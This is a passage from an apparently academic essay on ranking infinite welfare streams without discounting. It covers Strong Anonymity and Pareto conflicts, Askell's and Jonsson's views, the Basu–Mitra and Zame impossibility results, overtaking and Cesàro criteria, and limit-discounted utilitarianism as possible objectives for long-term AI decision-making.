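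Coarser measurement can thus reconcile Strong Anonymity with Weak Pareto, but it ignores some enormous gains. It cannot reconcile Strong Anonymity with Strong Pareto, because Van Liedekerke's example uses only two levels.

However, the conflict is not an argument for discounting. Strong Pareto is compatible with the weaker conditions, with Finite Anonymity and with Isomorphism Invariance, even if no explicit formula can then rank every pair of streams. Discounting by date violates both, so it gives up more than the conflict requires.

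### What the entries in a stream stand for

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether to give up Strong Anonymity or Pareto. If we put an empty period in front of (1, 2, 3, …), we get (0, 1, 2, 3, …). Ord points out that we get the same stream by subtracting 1 from every entry. The change could be a harmless delay or a loss for everyone, and to tell which, we need to know whose welfare each entry measures.

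Asheim and colleagues (2022) set out three readings of the entries, taken from the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel. They may stand for one representative of each generation, a fixed set of people who exist in every outcome, or whoever exists in a given outcome, with different people in different outcomes.

If each entry represents a generation, the entries have a natural order, and Strong Anonymity is hard to defend. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, compares two futures. In future A, generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have the low welfare levels 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, while every other generation has 1,000,000. In future B, those generations have 1,000,000 and the rest have the low levels. Among the first million generations, only six do badly in A and only six do well in B. But each future contains every low level once and the high level infinitely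 often, so each is a reordering of the other, and Strong Anonymity ranks them as equally good.

Under Strong Anonymity, A and B are equally good. If the objective also counts raising one generation in B from 0.75 to 0.76 as an improvement, it must prefer the improved B to A. Lauwers would allow only reorderings that preserve how frequently each kind of generation occurs, since a weekly event differs from a yearly one even if both happen infinitely many times.

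Frequency means much less for a set of people in no particular order. Lauwers gives the example of the whole numbers, half of which are odd if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4, … but only a third if we list the same numbers as 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, ….

On the reading where the same people exist in every outcome, they have no natural order, but each person in one outcome can naturally be paired with the same person in another. Isomorphism Invariance suits this case well because it treats people alike while keeping the information about who gains and who loses, which Strong Anonymity discards.

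Equal treatment under every reordering also rules out comparing outcomes by their average over time, since that average depends on the order. For the same reason, as Asheim and colleagues explain, an objective that adds up gains and losses may rely only on sums that converge unconditionally, meaning to the same total in every order. It could not assign the value ln 2 to a policy with a gain of 1, a loss of 1/2, a gain of 1/3 and so on, because adding these in another order can give a different total.

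Strong Anonymity is easiest to defend if different people exist in each outcome. In the 2020 paper, Asheim and colleagues give the example of climate policy, which affects how many children people have and which children are born. The 500th person in one outcome is then a different person from the 500th in another, so comparing their welfare doesn't show that anyone gained or lost. If we cannot observe who the future people will be, their numbering is arbitrary. A stream and its reordering may then describe the same outcome, in which case they must be equally good.

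This reading fits many of the choices an AI system would face. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves's point that even helping someone across the street probably changes who is born a few centuries later. But not knowing who people will be is different from not knowing when they will live. Lauwers's futures A and B differ in how often generations do well, and we can see this without knowing who anyone is. The argument therefore supports Strong Anonymity only if the timing and frequency of good lives should not matter either.

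Pareto and Strong Anonymity conflict even if a designer uses Pareto only when the same people exist in both outcomes and Strong Anonymity only when they don't. Suppose the same people exist in both of Van Liedekerke's streams, and consider a third outcome in which entirely different people have the levels (1, 0, 1, 0, …). By Strong Anonymity, the third outcome is as good as each of the other two, since all three contain the same levels. The first two must therefore be equally good, but Pareto implies that one of them is better.

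### Askell's case for Pareto

Askell would keep Pareto for people and give up Strong Anonymity. The thesis illustrates why with infinitely many islands that have four inhabitants each. In a world called Balmy, three of the four people on every island are happy. In Blustery, only one is. Balmy looks much better. But the same people live in both worlds, in different places, and they fall into three infinite groups:

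| Group | In Balmy | In Blustery |
|---|---|---|
| X | happy | happy |
| Y | miserable | happy |
| Z | miserable | miserable |

Nobody is worse off in Blustery, and infinitely many people are better off. The happy people are just spread more thinly. Askell concludes that Blustery is better, because ethics is about how people's lives go and not about the pattern of welfare across space and time.

Discounting by date fails this test even when everyone gains. Suppose a policy would delay everyone's birth by a century, perhaps by storing embryos, and make each life twice as good. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the discounted total would fall to 74% of what it was, so the objective would reject the policy.

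The best-known challenge to Pareto comes from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero, who imagine a football team with infinitely many players. The players' talents are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and each player's shirt shows their talent. Training then raises every player's talent by one. The players can pass their shirts along the line so that each shirt matches its wearer's talent again, and the team needs no new shirts. Hamkins and Montero infer that the team is no better than before. Askell replies that, whichever player you were, you would be better after the training. If everyone in a world would prefer another world, that is a strong reason to think the other world is better.

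The reply is more convincing for welfare than for football. A team exists to win matches, so the range of talent on it may be all that matters. But people's lives matter for their own sake, and every life has improved in the example with welfare levels between 0 and 1.

Askell's view is still impartial in one respect. If two pairs of worlds differ only in which individuals fill the roles, both pairs must be ranked the same way. This requirement corresponds to Isomorphism Invariance for streams. The ranking can depend on whether the same person exists in both worlds of a pair, but not on who that person is.

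The drawback is that many pairs of outcomes become incomparable, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good. Goodman and Lederman give a short version of Askell's proof. Let A and B be two infinite groups with no members in common. In world w, everyone in A has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In world v, everyone in B has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0.

1. Pair off the members of A and B, and swap each pair's welfare in both worlds. This turns w into v and v into w. By Isomorphism Invariance, neither can be better than the other, so they are either equally good or incomparable.
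2. Suppose they are equally good. Lower one member of A from 1 to 0 to get a new world, w⁻. By Strong Pareto, w is better than w⁻, so v is better than w⁻ as well.
3. The members of A who still have 1 are infinite in number, so we can pair them off with B too. By the reasoning in step 1, v cannot be better than w⁻. This contradicts step 2, so w and v must be incomparable.

Askell extends the argument to worlds with entirely different populations. Suppose that one world has three happy people and one miserable person on every island, that a second has one happy person and three miserable people on every island, and that no one exists in both. Askell argues that the first world isn't even at least as good as the second, although most people would call it better. The argument uses two further worlds. One looks exactly like the first world but contains the second world's people, and the other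 looks exactly like the second world but contains the first world's people.

Each world has infinitely many happy and infinitely many miserable people, so Askell can make a copy of each world by reassigning who is happy and who is miserable. The copies can be chosen so that moving from the more miserable world to the copy of the happier one makes some people worse off and nobody better off, while moving from the happier world to the copy of the more miserable one makes some people better off and nobody worse off. If the happier world were at least as good as the more miserable one, its copy would also have to be at least as good as the other copy. Together with Pareto, this would make the happier world better than itself. A similar construction shows that the more miserable world is not at least as good as the happier one either.

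Askell expects almost all infinite worlds to be incomparable, because they will contain infinitely many people at each of many welfare levels. An AI system with this objective could still choose between actions that affect finitely many people whose identities are fixed. When actions affect infinitely many people, it would often have no ranking to follow. Askell admits that this creates serious puzzles about which actions are permissible, and that rejecting Pareto may be the least bad option.

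### The case that identities should not matter

One way to reject Pareto is to hold that experiences matter but that it makes no difference who has them. Askell attributes such a view to Parfit and tests it with two endless futures in which one person is alive at a time and every day is equally good. In the first, each person lives for a single day, while in the second, the same people each live for 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Both futures are an endless series of good days, so there is no difference between them if only experiences count, even though everyone lives 100,000 times as long in the second.

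A defender could reply that we prefer long lives because they usually add good days to the total in a finite world, and here they do not. The reply is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the objective should benefit people. Askell adds that the view still needs a method for ranking futures that contain infinitely many good and infinitely many bad experiences.

Jonsson proposes a more moderate alternative. For moral purposes, the person born at a given time in one future is the counterpart of whoever is born at that time in another. This follows Parfit's No Difference View, on which it should make no moral difference that a choice changes who will exist. Jonsson applies it to Parfit's case of a society that can conserve a natural resource or use it up. With one person per period, the two futures might be

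conservation: (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …)
depletion: (3, 3, 1, 1, 1, …)

If the two futures contain different people, Pareto for people can't compare them. If we pair people by when they are born, conservation is worse for the first two and better for everyone after that. Jonsson can then use a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. Under this principle, one future is better than another if, with finitely many exceptions, everyone in the first has welfare above some number and everyone in the second has welfare below a smaller number. The principle ranks conservation higher, as nearly everyone would expect.

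Jonsson's pairing conflicts with Pareto for people when the same people can be born at different times. If Askell's islands are turned into a sequence of births, Balmy becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …) and Blustery becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …). Balmy is at least as good for whoever is born at each date, so Jonsson must prefer it. But Blustery is at least as good for each actual person, so Askell must prefer Blustery.

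In that case Askell's verdict seems right, since choosing Balmy makes infinitely many people miserable and helps nobody. But the case assumes that the same infinitely many people will exist whatever we do, and that our choice changes only the order of their births. Real policies usually change who is born. Pareto for people then gives little guidance, but Jonsson's pairing can still recommend conserving the resource, which is a considerable advantage for an AI system that makes long-term policy. Jonsson's approach uses the order of births to compare futures without having to give earlier births more weight.

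## Why no explicit formula is both impartial and sensitive to every gain

Strong Anonymity conflicts with Pareto, so an objective that responds to every gain can satisfy only a weaker kind of impartiality, such as Finite Anonymity, which covers only swaps among finitely many people. Complete rankings that satisfy both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto exist, but nobody can construct one explicitly or represent it with a numerical score.

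### What the two conditions settle

Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto together rank some pairs of streams without any further assumption. Take

(0, 3, 1, 1, 1, …)
(2, 0, 1, 1, 1, …)

Swapping the first two people's levels in the upper stream gives (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), which is better than the lower stream for the first person and the same for everyone else, so the upper stream is better. This comparison follows the Suppes–Sen principle, by which one stream is at least as good as another if some reordering of finitely many of its entries leaves nobody worse off than in the other. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, points out that every ranking that meets both conditions must agree with this principle wherever it applies.

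The principle ranks very few pairs of streams. It cannot compare (3, 0, 1, 1, …) with (2, 2, 1, 1, …) because it ignores the size of gains and losses. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) gives another pair that it leaves unranked, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) explains that if we pick two streams at random, drawing each person's welfare uniformly from 0 to 1, the probability that the principle ranks them is zero.

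### A complete ranking exists

In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete ranking agrees with the Suppes–Sen principle and also ranks every pair the principle leaves unranked. His proof uses Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that every partial ranking extends to a complete one.

The idea behind Szpilrajn's theorem is to take an unranked pair of streams, rank it either way, add whatever follows from that decision, and go on to the next pair. This would be an explicit procedure if all the streams could be put in a list, but there are too many for even an infinite list, so the theorem relies on the axiom of choice. This axiom guarantees that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each, even when nobody can state a rule for picking.

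Svensson's proof therefore doesn't show how the ranking treats pairs that the two conditions leave open. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, recalls that the mathematician Hermann Weyl compared proofs of this kind to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is.

### No such ranking is continuous

In 1965, Peter Diamond published a result that he credited to Menahem Yaari. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking that meets both conditions is continuous in the uniform topology. In this topology, two streams are close only if everyone's welfare is nearly the same in both. A ranking is continuous if, whenever a sequence of streams converges to a limit and every stream in the sequence is at least as good as a fixed stream y, the limit is also at least as good as y, and the same holds for "at most as good".

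One stream is enough to show the conflict:

x = (0, 1, 1/2, 1, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, …)

Groups of one, two, three, four people and so on follow the first person. In the group of n people, the levels rise in equal steps from 1/n to 1.

1. Choose a group of n people. Give its top level, 1, to the first person in the stream, move everyone in the group down one step, and give the lowest member the first person's 0. The first person gains 1 and n people lose 1/n each. Only n + 1 people have exchanged levels, so by Finite Anonymity the new stream is as good as x.
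2. Do the same with larger and larger groups. The individual losses shrink towards zero, so the new streams close in on a stream in which the first person has 1 and everyone else has the same as in x.
3. By continuity, this limit is as good as x. But it is better for the first person and worse for nobody, so by Strong Pareto it is better than x.

At every stage, the losses add up to exactly 1, the same as the gain. They disappear only in the limit, because the uniform topology measures distance by the largest individual loss, regardless of how many people bear it. Someone who adds up welfare would deny that a million losses of a millionth each are nearly the same as no loss. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to impartiality. Svensson himself, quoted by Dubey and colleagues, wrote that continuity in this setting "reflects a value judgment".

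Giving up continuity still creates a practical problem. In the example, an error of 1/n in measuring each person's welfare could hide a difference as large as the first person's whole gain, no matter how large n is.

### No numerical score exists

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no objective that gives each stream a real number satisfies both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto. Their result does not require the objective to be continuous, and it holds even if there are only two possible welfare levels, 0 and 1.

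To see why, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and give one to each person as a label. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which people with labels below r have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Let z(r) be the same stream, except that the first person on the list who had 0 now has 1.

| Person's label | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
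| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| z(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| z(0.3) with the first two people swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| x(0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

1. By Strong Pareto, z(0.3) has a higher score than x(0.3), so there is a gap between their scores.
2. By Finite Anonymity, swapping the first two people in z(0.3) leaves its score the same.
3. After the swap, everyone with welfare 1 in z(0.3) also has 1 in x(0.4). But x(0.4) gives 1 to infinitely many more people, such as the person labelled 3/8. By Strong Pareto, x(0.4) has a higher score than z(0.3).
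4. The gap between the scores of x(0.4) and z(0.4) therefore lies entirely above the gap for 0.3. The same argument works for any two values of r, so every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap.
5. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction, so each gap would need a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scores can exist.

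The difficulty also arises for incomplete rankings. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) restates the theorem as a fact about the Suppes–Sen principle alone. The principle ranks few pairs, but no numerical score can agree with all of those rankings.

Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) prove in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that the conflict remains even if we relax Strong Pareto so that the score need not rise when only finitely many people gain.

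It is easy to satisfy either condition alone. A discounted sum satisfies Strong Pareto. The limit inferior of a bounded stream is the lowest level that infinitely many of its members come arbitrarily close to. It satisfies Finite Anonymity but violates Strong Pareto, because it does not change when only finitely many people gain or lose.

An AI system that maximises expected value needs scores, but a system could instead choose by comparing options in pairs. Dubey and colleagues give the example of dictionary order, which ranks two streams by the first entry at which they differ. It compares every pair and meets Strong Pareto. It has no numerical score, but a person can write the rule down in one sentence. Dictionary order is far from impartial, because it gives the earliest person absolute priority, but it shows that Basu and Mitra's theorem leaves open whether an explicit impartial rule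 can work without scores.

### No complete ranking can be constructed

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that there is no such rule. Zame and Lauwers confirmed this in different ways.

Zame's argument uses probability. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto, and we generate two random streams, v and w, by tossing a fair coin to set each person's welfare to 0 or 1.

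1. Assume that there is a definite probability that w is better than v. Reordering finitely many people in either stream makes no difference to whether w is better. By a standard theorem about independent trials, the Hewitt–Savage law, the probability must then be 0 or 1.
2. We made v and w in the same way, so the probability that v is better must be the same. Both cannot be 1, so both are 0, and the two streams are almost certainly equally good.
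3. We can therefore fix a stream v that is as good as almost every random w. If we turn over the first person's coin in w, the result is just as random as before, so it is almost certainly as good as v too, and hence as good as the original w.
4. But turning over that coin makes the first person better or worse off and changes nothing for anyone else. By Strong Pareto, the two versions of w cannot be equally good.

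So the assumption in step 1 was wrong, and there is no definite probability that one stream is better than the other. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-measurable. When welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame proves the same result using only Weak Pareto.

Non-measurable sets do not arise in ordinary mathematics. In 1970 Robert Solovay described a version of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It keeps the usual axioms but replaces the axiom of choice with a weaker one, dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the last. Dependent choice is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis. In Solovay's version, no complete ranking of streams is both impartial and sensitive to every gain, so no one can prove from the weaker axioms that such a ranking exists.

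Zame proves that the standard axioms of set theory, even with the full axiom of choice, are not enough to prove that any specific formula defines a complete ranking that is both impartial and sensitive to every gain.

Lauwers uses a different strange object, a non-Ramsey colouring. Suppose we colour every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue. The colouring is non-Ramsey if every infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours. (The name comes from a theorem by Frank Ramsey, who also devised the Ramsey rule.) Lauwers shows how a complete impartial ranking would produce a non-Ramsey colouring, but no such colouring exists in Solovay's version of set theory.

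An infinite set of whole numbers, such as 3, 5, 9, 14, …, cuts the line of people into blocks: 3 to 4, 5 to 8, 9 to 13, and so on. In future A, only the people in odd-numbered blocks are happy, and in future B, only those in even-numbered blocks are. Everyone else is miserable. We colour the set red if B is better and blue otherwise. If we remove 3 from a red set, the futures trade places, except that the people in the first block are now miserable in both, and the set turns blue. With a blue set, we may have to remove more numbers, but Lauwers shows that we can always find a red subset. The proof works even if the ranking has to respond only when infinitely many people gain.

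The economist Ram Sewak Dubey extended Lauwers's result to Weak Pareto in 2011. The extension holds whenever the possible welfare levels contain a chain that is endless in both directions, like the integers.

### Ranking almost every pair

Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that some complete ranking meets Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto and places one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. This refutes Zame's further claim that an impartial ranking would leave almost all pairs either tied or unranked.

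Their proof slightly changes Svensson's. They first group together all streams that are finite reorderings of one another, since these have to be equally good. They then extend the Suppes–Sen principle to a complete ranking of the groups with no ties. Two random streams almost never belong to the same group, so the ranking almost always places one above the other.

Zame's mistake does not affect the other theorems. Zame correctly showed that the set of pairs in which the first stream is better contains no measurable set of positive size, and neither does the set in which the second is better. Zame then wrongly inferred that the two sets combined contain none either. In their correction, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen add that the best bounds on the probability that one random stream beats the other under their ranking are 0 and 1. An agent with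 this objective would almost always prefer one of two random futures but could not determine how likely it was to prefer the first.

The new result removes the objection that impartial rankings would be too indecisive to guide anyone. But it does not provide a ranking that anyone could use, because it still relies on Szpilrajn's theorem. It also gives no reason for almost all of the strict preferences, because the Suppes–Sen principle settles almost none of the pairs and the rest are ordered arbitrarily. Ordering those remaining pairs the opposite way would meet the two conditions equally well.

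### Whether a program could follow one anyway

The theorems are about all possible streams, but a machine can only consider streams that have a finite description, such as "everyone has 1" or a short program that prints the entries. The theorems therefore do not rule out programming a complete, impartial objective that responds to every gain.

All finite descriptions fit on one infinite list, which removes both of the earlier obstacles. Svensson's method of filling the gaps one at a time no longer needs the axiom of choice. Basu and Mitra's proof no longer applies, because it needs a separate stream for every real number, and most real numbers have no finite description. Any ranking of the items on a list can be represented by a numerical score. So an objective that is impartial and sensitive to every gain exists for the streams that a machine can describe, but it may be impossible to compute.

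Suppose first that a program reads a stream one entry at a time and can calculate the stream's score to any accuracy we choose. Such a program cannot satisfy both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto, and the proof needs no set theory. If everyone in the stream has 0, the program reads some finite number of entries, say the first million, to calculate the score to within 0.001. If person 1,000,001 had 1 instead of 0, the program would read the same entries and give the same answer, so the true scores of the two streams differ by at most 0.002. By Finite Anonymity, the same gain to the first person must change the score by the same amount. This argument works for any accuracy, so the first person's gain cannot change the score at all, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

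Discounting avoids this problem because the later a gain comes, the less it affects the score. This declining weight makes a discounted sum easy to compute, but it also violates Finite Anonymity.

A program could instead inspect a stream's description, but some descriptions are too hard to interpret. For example, a stream can be defined by testing any second program and giving the nth person welfare 1 if the program being tested stops at exactly its nth step, and 0 otherwise. By Strong Pareto, this stream is better than one in which everyone has 0 if and only if the program being tested eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program stops. A discounting agent can't decide it either, but after enough steps it can ignore any remaining difference as too small to matter. An impartial agent never reaches that point, because a person's gain counts in full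 however late it comes.

A program can succeed, though, if the descriptions are simple enough. Suppose that every entry is a fraction or a whole number, and that every stream eventually repeats a block of entries forever. The program can rank these streams by their long-run average. If two streams have the same average, it subtracts n times that average from each stream's running total after n people, and ranks higher the stream for which this difference is larger on average. This rule compares every pair of streams. Swapping finitely many people changes neither the long-run average nor the average difference. A gain to infinitely many people, with no losses, raises the long-run average, and a gain to finitely many raises the average difference.

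Even this rule is not fully impartial. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because the first stream's running total is higher half the time and never lower. Finite Anonymity permits this, since turning one stream into the other requires moving infinitely many people.

The impossibility therefore depends on which futures a system must be able to evaluate. If its forecasts always end in a repeating pattern, designers can give it a complete objective that meets both conditions. A system that must evaluate any future it might come to believe in needs a more general rule, and Lauwers states that an explicit rule can have at most two of completeness, Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto. Discounting gives up Finite Anonymity, and the limit inferior gives up Strong Pareto. Lauwers would rather give up completeness, leaving some pairs unranked, and sees these gaps as a consequence of taking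 an unbiased position. An AI system with an incomplete objective would still have to act when its options are unranked, so its designers would need to decide how.

Lauwers also suggests combining an impartial rule with a second step. For example, a system could first rank streams by the limit inferior and use a discounted sum only to break ties. This rule is complete and explicit, and it meets Strong Pareto. But any two options that differ for only finitely many people tie at the first step, so discounting would decide all those choices and still favor earlier people.

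### How many people must gain

A numerical score that satisfies Finite Anonymity must ignore some gains. Dubey and Laguzzi examine a condition they call Almost Weak Pareto, under which one stream is better than another if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. For example, a climate policy might help everyone born after 2100 and leave everyone born earlier as they were. Almost Weak Pareto counts this as an improvement, but Weak Pareto does not, because some people gain nothing.

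They prove that a score can satisfy Finite Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no chain that is endless in both directions. The same restriction applies to Weak Pareto, so requiring the stronger Almost Weak Pareto does not restrict the welfare levels any further. If the levels do contain such a chain, no complete ranking that meets both conditions can be explicitly constructed. The table combines their result with earlier ones collected in their paper and by Dubey and colleagues.

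| Who must gain for the score to rise, if nobody loses | When a score with Finite Anonymity exists |
|---|---|
| At least one person (Strong Pareto) | Never, if there are two or more levels |
| Infinitely many people | Never, if there are two or more levels |
| A share of people that stays above some positive minimum in the long run | Only with finitely many levels |
| A share of people that approaches 100% | Only with finitely many levels |
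| All but finitely many people (Almost Weak Pareto) | Only if the levels contain no endless two-way chain |
| Everyone (Weak Pareto) | Only if the levels contain no endless two-way chain |

A finite set of welfare levels contains no such chain, so if a machine records welfare in whole points from 0 to 100, some score satisfies Almost Weak Pareto. That score would not reflect any gain too small to change the recorded number.

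Suppose each person is at level 0 or level 1. Dubey and Laguzzi's method counts the people at the lowest level, so it registers a gain to a single person when finitely many people are at 0. But it treats (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as no better than a world in which everyone has 0, because both have infinitely many people at 0.

With finitely many welfare levels, designers could instead use a long-run average as the score, defined as the limit inferior of the average welfare of the first n people as n grows. The economist Henrik Petri showed in 2019 that this satisfies the third condition in the table. If welfare is measured in whole points, every gain is worth at least 1, so if at least a tenth of people gain in the long run and nobody loses, the score rises by at least 0.1. With infinitely many levels, the gains could shrink from person to person and leave the average unchanged. The long-run average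 ranks (0, 1, 0, 1, …) above a stream of zeros, but gains to only finitely many people don't change it.

The two scores also differ in what their sizes mean, which matters for an agent that takes risks. Dubey and Laguzzi's general construction compares a stream with an endless list of benchmarks. It adds 1/2 to the score if the stream is at least as good as the first benchmark, 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, and so on. Reordering the benchmarks would keep the same ranking of streams but change the gaps between their scores, so an agent that maximised the expected score could accept a gamble under one order and refuse it under another. With the long-run average, a difference of one point always means one point of welfare per person, so the agent can weigh it against a probability.

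## Comparing infinite futures without discounting

Any explicit rule that treats people equally and responds to every gain must leave some pairs of futures unranked. How much this matters depends on which pairs they are. Several rules compare infinite streams without weighting them by date, and they disagree about these three pairs:

- (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, 1, …)
- (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …)
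- (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and (0, 1/2, 1/4, …)

In each pair, the second stream is the first one delayed by one period, with a 0 added at the start. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether the entries represent dates or people.

### Comparing running totals

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965. Under this criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total, added up date by date, eventually moves ahead of the other's and stays ahead.

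When we compare a stream with its own delay, the lead after n periods is the stream's nth entry. In the first pair the lead is always 1, so the undelayed stream is better. In the third pair the lead halves each period, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, but never reaches zero, so the undelayed stream is again better, although both streams add up to 1. In the second pair the lead alternates between 1 and 0, so neither stream stays ahead and the rule does not rank them.

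A slightly different rule, David Gale's catching-up criterion, treats one stream as at least as good as another if any shortfall shrinks towards zero in the long run. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above its delay, because the lead keeps returning to 1 and never falls below 0. It ranks the third pair as equal, because the lead shrinks to zero. But Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) point out in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* that neither rule can rank a stream against its delay when the delay is partly compensated. If we delay (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and put 0.3 in the gap instead of 0, the undelayed stream's lead alternates between 0.7 and −0.3 forever.

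Running totals also need a first date, which Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan's expansion rules do not. In the version Bostrom gives, one world is better than another if, starting from any finite set of people, we can add finitely many more so that it has more total welfare and keeps its lead whoever we add next. This rule ranks (2, 2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 3, 1, 1, …), because the first stream has the higher total in every set of three or more people. It also ranks the first pair of test streams. It cannot rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because we can always reverse either stream's lead by adding enough people who do better in the other.

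For times and places, Vallentyne and Kagan have a stronger rule that expands only through connected regions. Suppose an immortal person has always existed and has daily welfare of either …, 3, 2, 3, 2, … or …, 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Every stretch of at least four days contains more welfare in the first life, so the first life is better by this rule. If there is a first day, the rule agrees with overtaking.

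The stronger rule's rankings depend on where people are. Bostrom points out that it ranks an infinite hotel where two in every three guests are happy above one where one in three is, although the guests could turn the first pattern into the second by changing rooms.

### The long-run average

The long-run average, or Cesàro average, is the limit of the average of the first n entries as n grows. Both streams in the first pair have an average of 1, both in the second have 1/2, and both in the third have 0, so the long-run average ranks the two streams in each pair as equal. A one-period delay or a gain for finitely many people never changes it.

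In *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, Nakamura (2026) accepts this insensitivity to get a ranking that is complete and continuous wherever the average exists. The ranking must place one stream above another if everyone gains by at least some fixed amount, but it need not do so for other improvements. Accepting the insensitivity is reasonable for comparing permanent policies, but not for an AI system that must also prevent temporary disasters.

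Some bounded streams have no average. For example, let welfare be 0 at date 1, from 2 to 3, from 6 to 11, from 24 to 47, and so on, each time from a factorial until just before its double, and 1 at all other dates. The average of the entries so far keeps falling to about 1/2 and climbing back to nearly 1. Nakamura shows how to extend the ranking to such streams, but the extension relies on a theorem that needs a form of the axiom of choice, and it can be done in many ways.

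### Letting the discount rate approach zero

Jonsson and Voorneveld use discounting as a method of calculation and then remove it. They subtract the second stream from the first, discount the differences by a factor δ, and see what happens to the sum as δ approaches 1. If the sum approaches a positive number or grows without limit, the first stream is better. They call this rule limit-discounted utilitarianism.

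For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and its delay, the discounted sum of the differences is

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … = 1/(1 + δ)

As δ approaches 1, this approaches 1/2, so the undelayed stream is better by 1/2. Its lead in the running totals alternates between 1 and 0, and 1/2 is halfway between them.

If a stream has discounted sum D, delaying it by one period multiplies the sum by δ, so the loss is (1 − δ)D. This is the stream's discounted average, which approaches its long-run average, if there is one, as δ approaches 1. In that limit, the loss from a one-period delay is 1 for (1, 1, 1, …), 1/2 for (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and 0 for (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …).

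The average is also the right compensation for reasons unrelated to discounting. Suppose we delay the stream (a, b, a, b, …) and fill the gap with a level c that makes the delayed stream as good as the original.

1. By stationarity, putting another c in front of both streams keeps them equally good. So (c, c, a, b, a, b, …) is as good as (c, a, b, a, b, …), and therefore as good as (a, b, a, b, …).
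2. The first and last of these streams differ only in their first two entries, which are c and c in one and a and b in the other.
3. If we compare finite changes by adding them up, 2c must equal a + b, so c is the average of a and b.

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that the limit rule is the only ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, compensates delays by the average, and depends only on the differences between streams, provided that those differences eventually repeat or have a finite sum. The rule also satisfies Finite Anonymity and stationarity.

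A reader commenting on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a blog post about this work, objected that any discounting agent effectively ignores everything beyond some horizon. This is true for any fixed δ below 1, but the horizon moves outwards without limit as δ approaches 1, so every date eventually falls within it.

Some pairs remain unranked. If we delay the stream with the factorial blocks, its discounted average keeps moving between 3/4 and 1 as δ approaches 1, so the rule does not determine whether 0.9 is enough compensation for the delay. Another reader of the post noted that the order of entries also matters, because it affects the long-run average.

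### Repeated decisions and Blackwell optimality

An AI system might never face the streams that the limit rule leaves unranked. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes the current state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) studies undiscounted processes with finitely many states and actions.

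In one example, the agent's first action settles which of these streams it gets:

(2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)
(c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)

The second stream is the first one delayed, with c as compensation. For any c between 0 and 2, the overtaking criterion leaves the agent without a best action. Ranking by average treats the two streams as equal, even if c is a million. Under the limit rule, the second stream is better exactly when c is above 1, which is the first stream's average.

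The limit rule can rank any two streams of expected rewards that come from stationary policies, in which the agent's action depends only on the current state. It can do this because the rewards approach a repeating pattern so quickly that their differences from it have a finite sum. Jonsson also proves that if a stationary policy is best under a ranking that meets five conditions, including Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and stationarity, it is also best among stationary policies under the limit rule.

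*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* suggests that such processes may cover every choice a real agent faces, because a brain can be in only finitely many states in a given period. The main concern raised in the post is that the rewards must stay fixed, while a real agent may learn, for instance, that insects are more conscious than it thought. The state could include the agent's beliefs, but an agent that never stops learning may then need infinitely many states.

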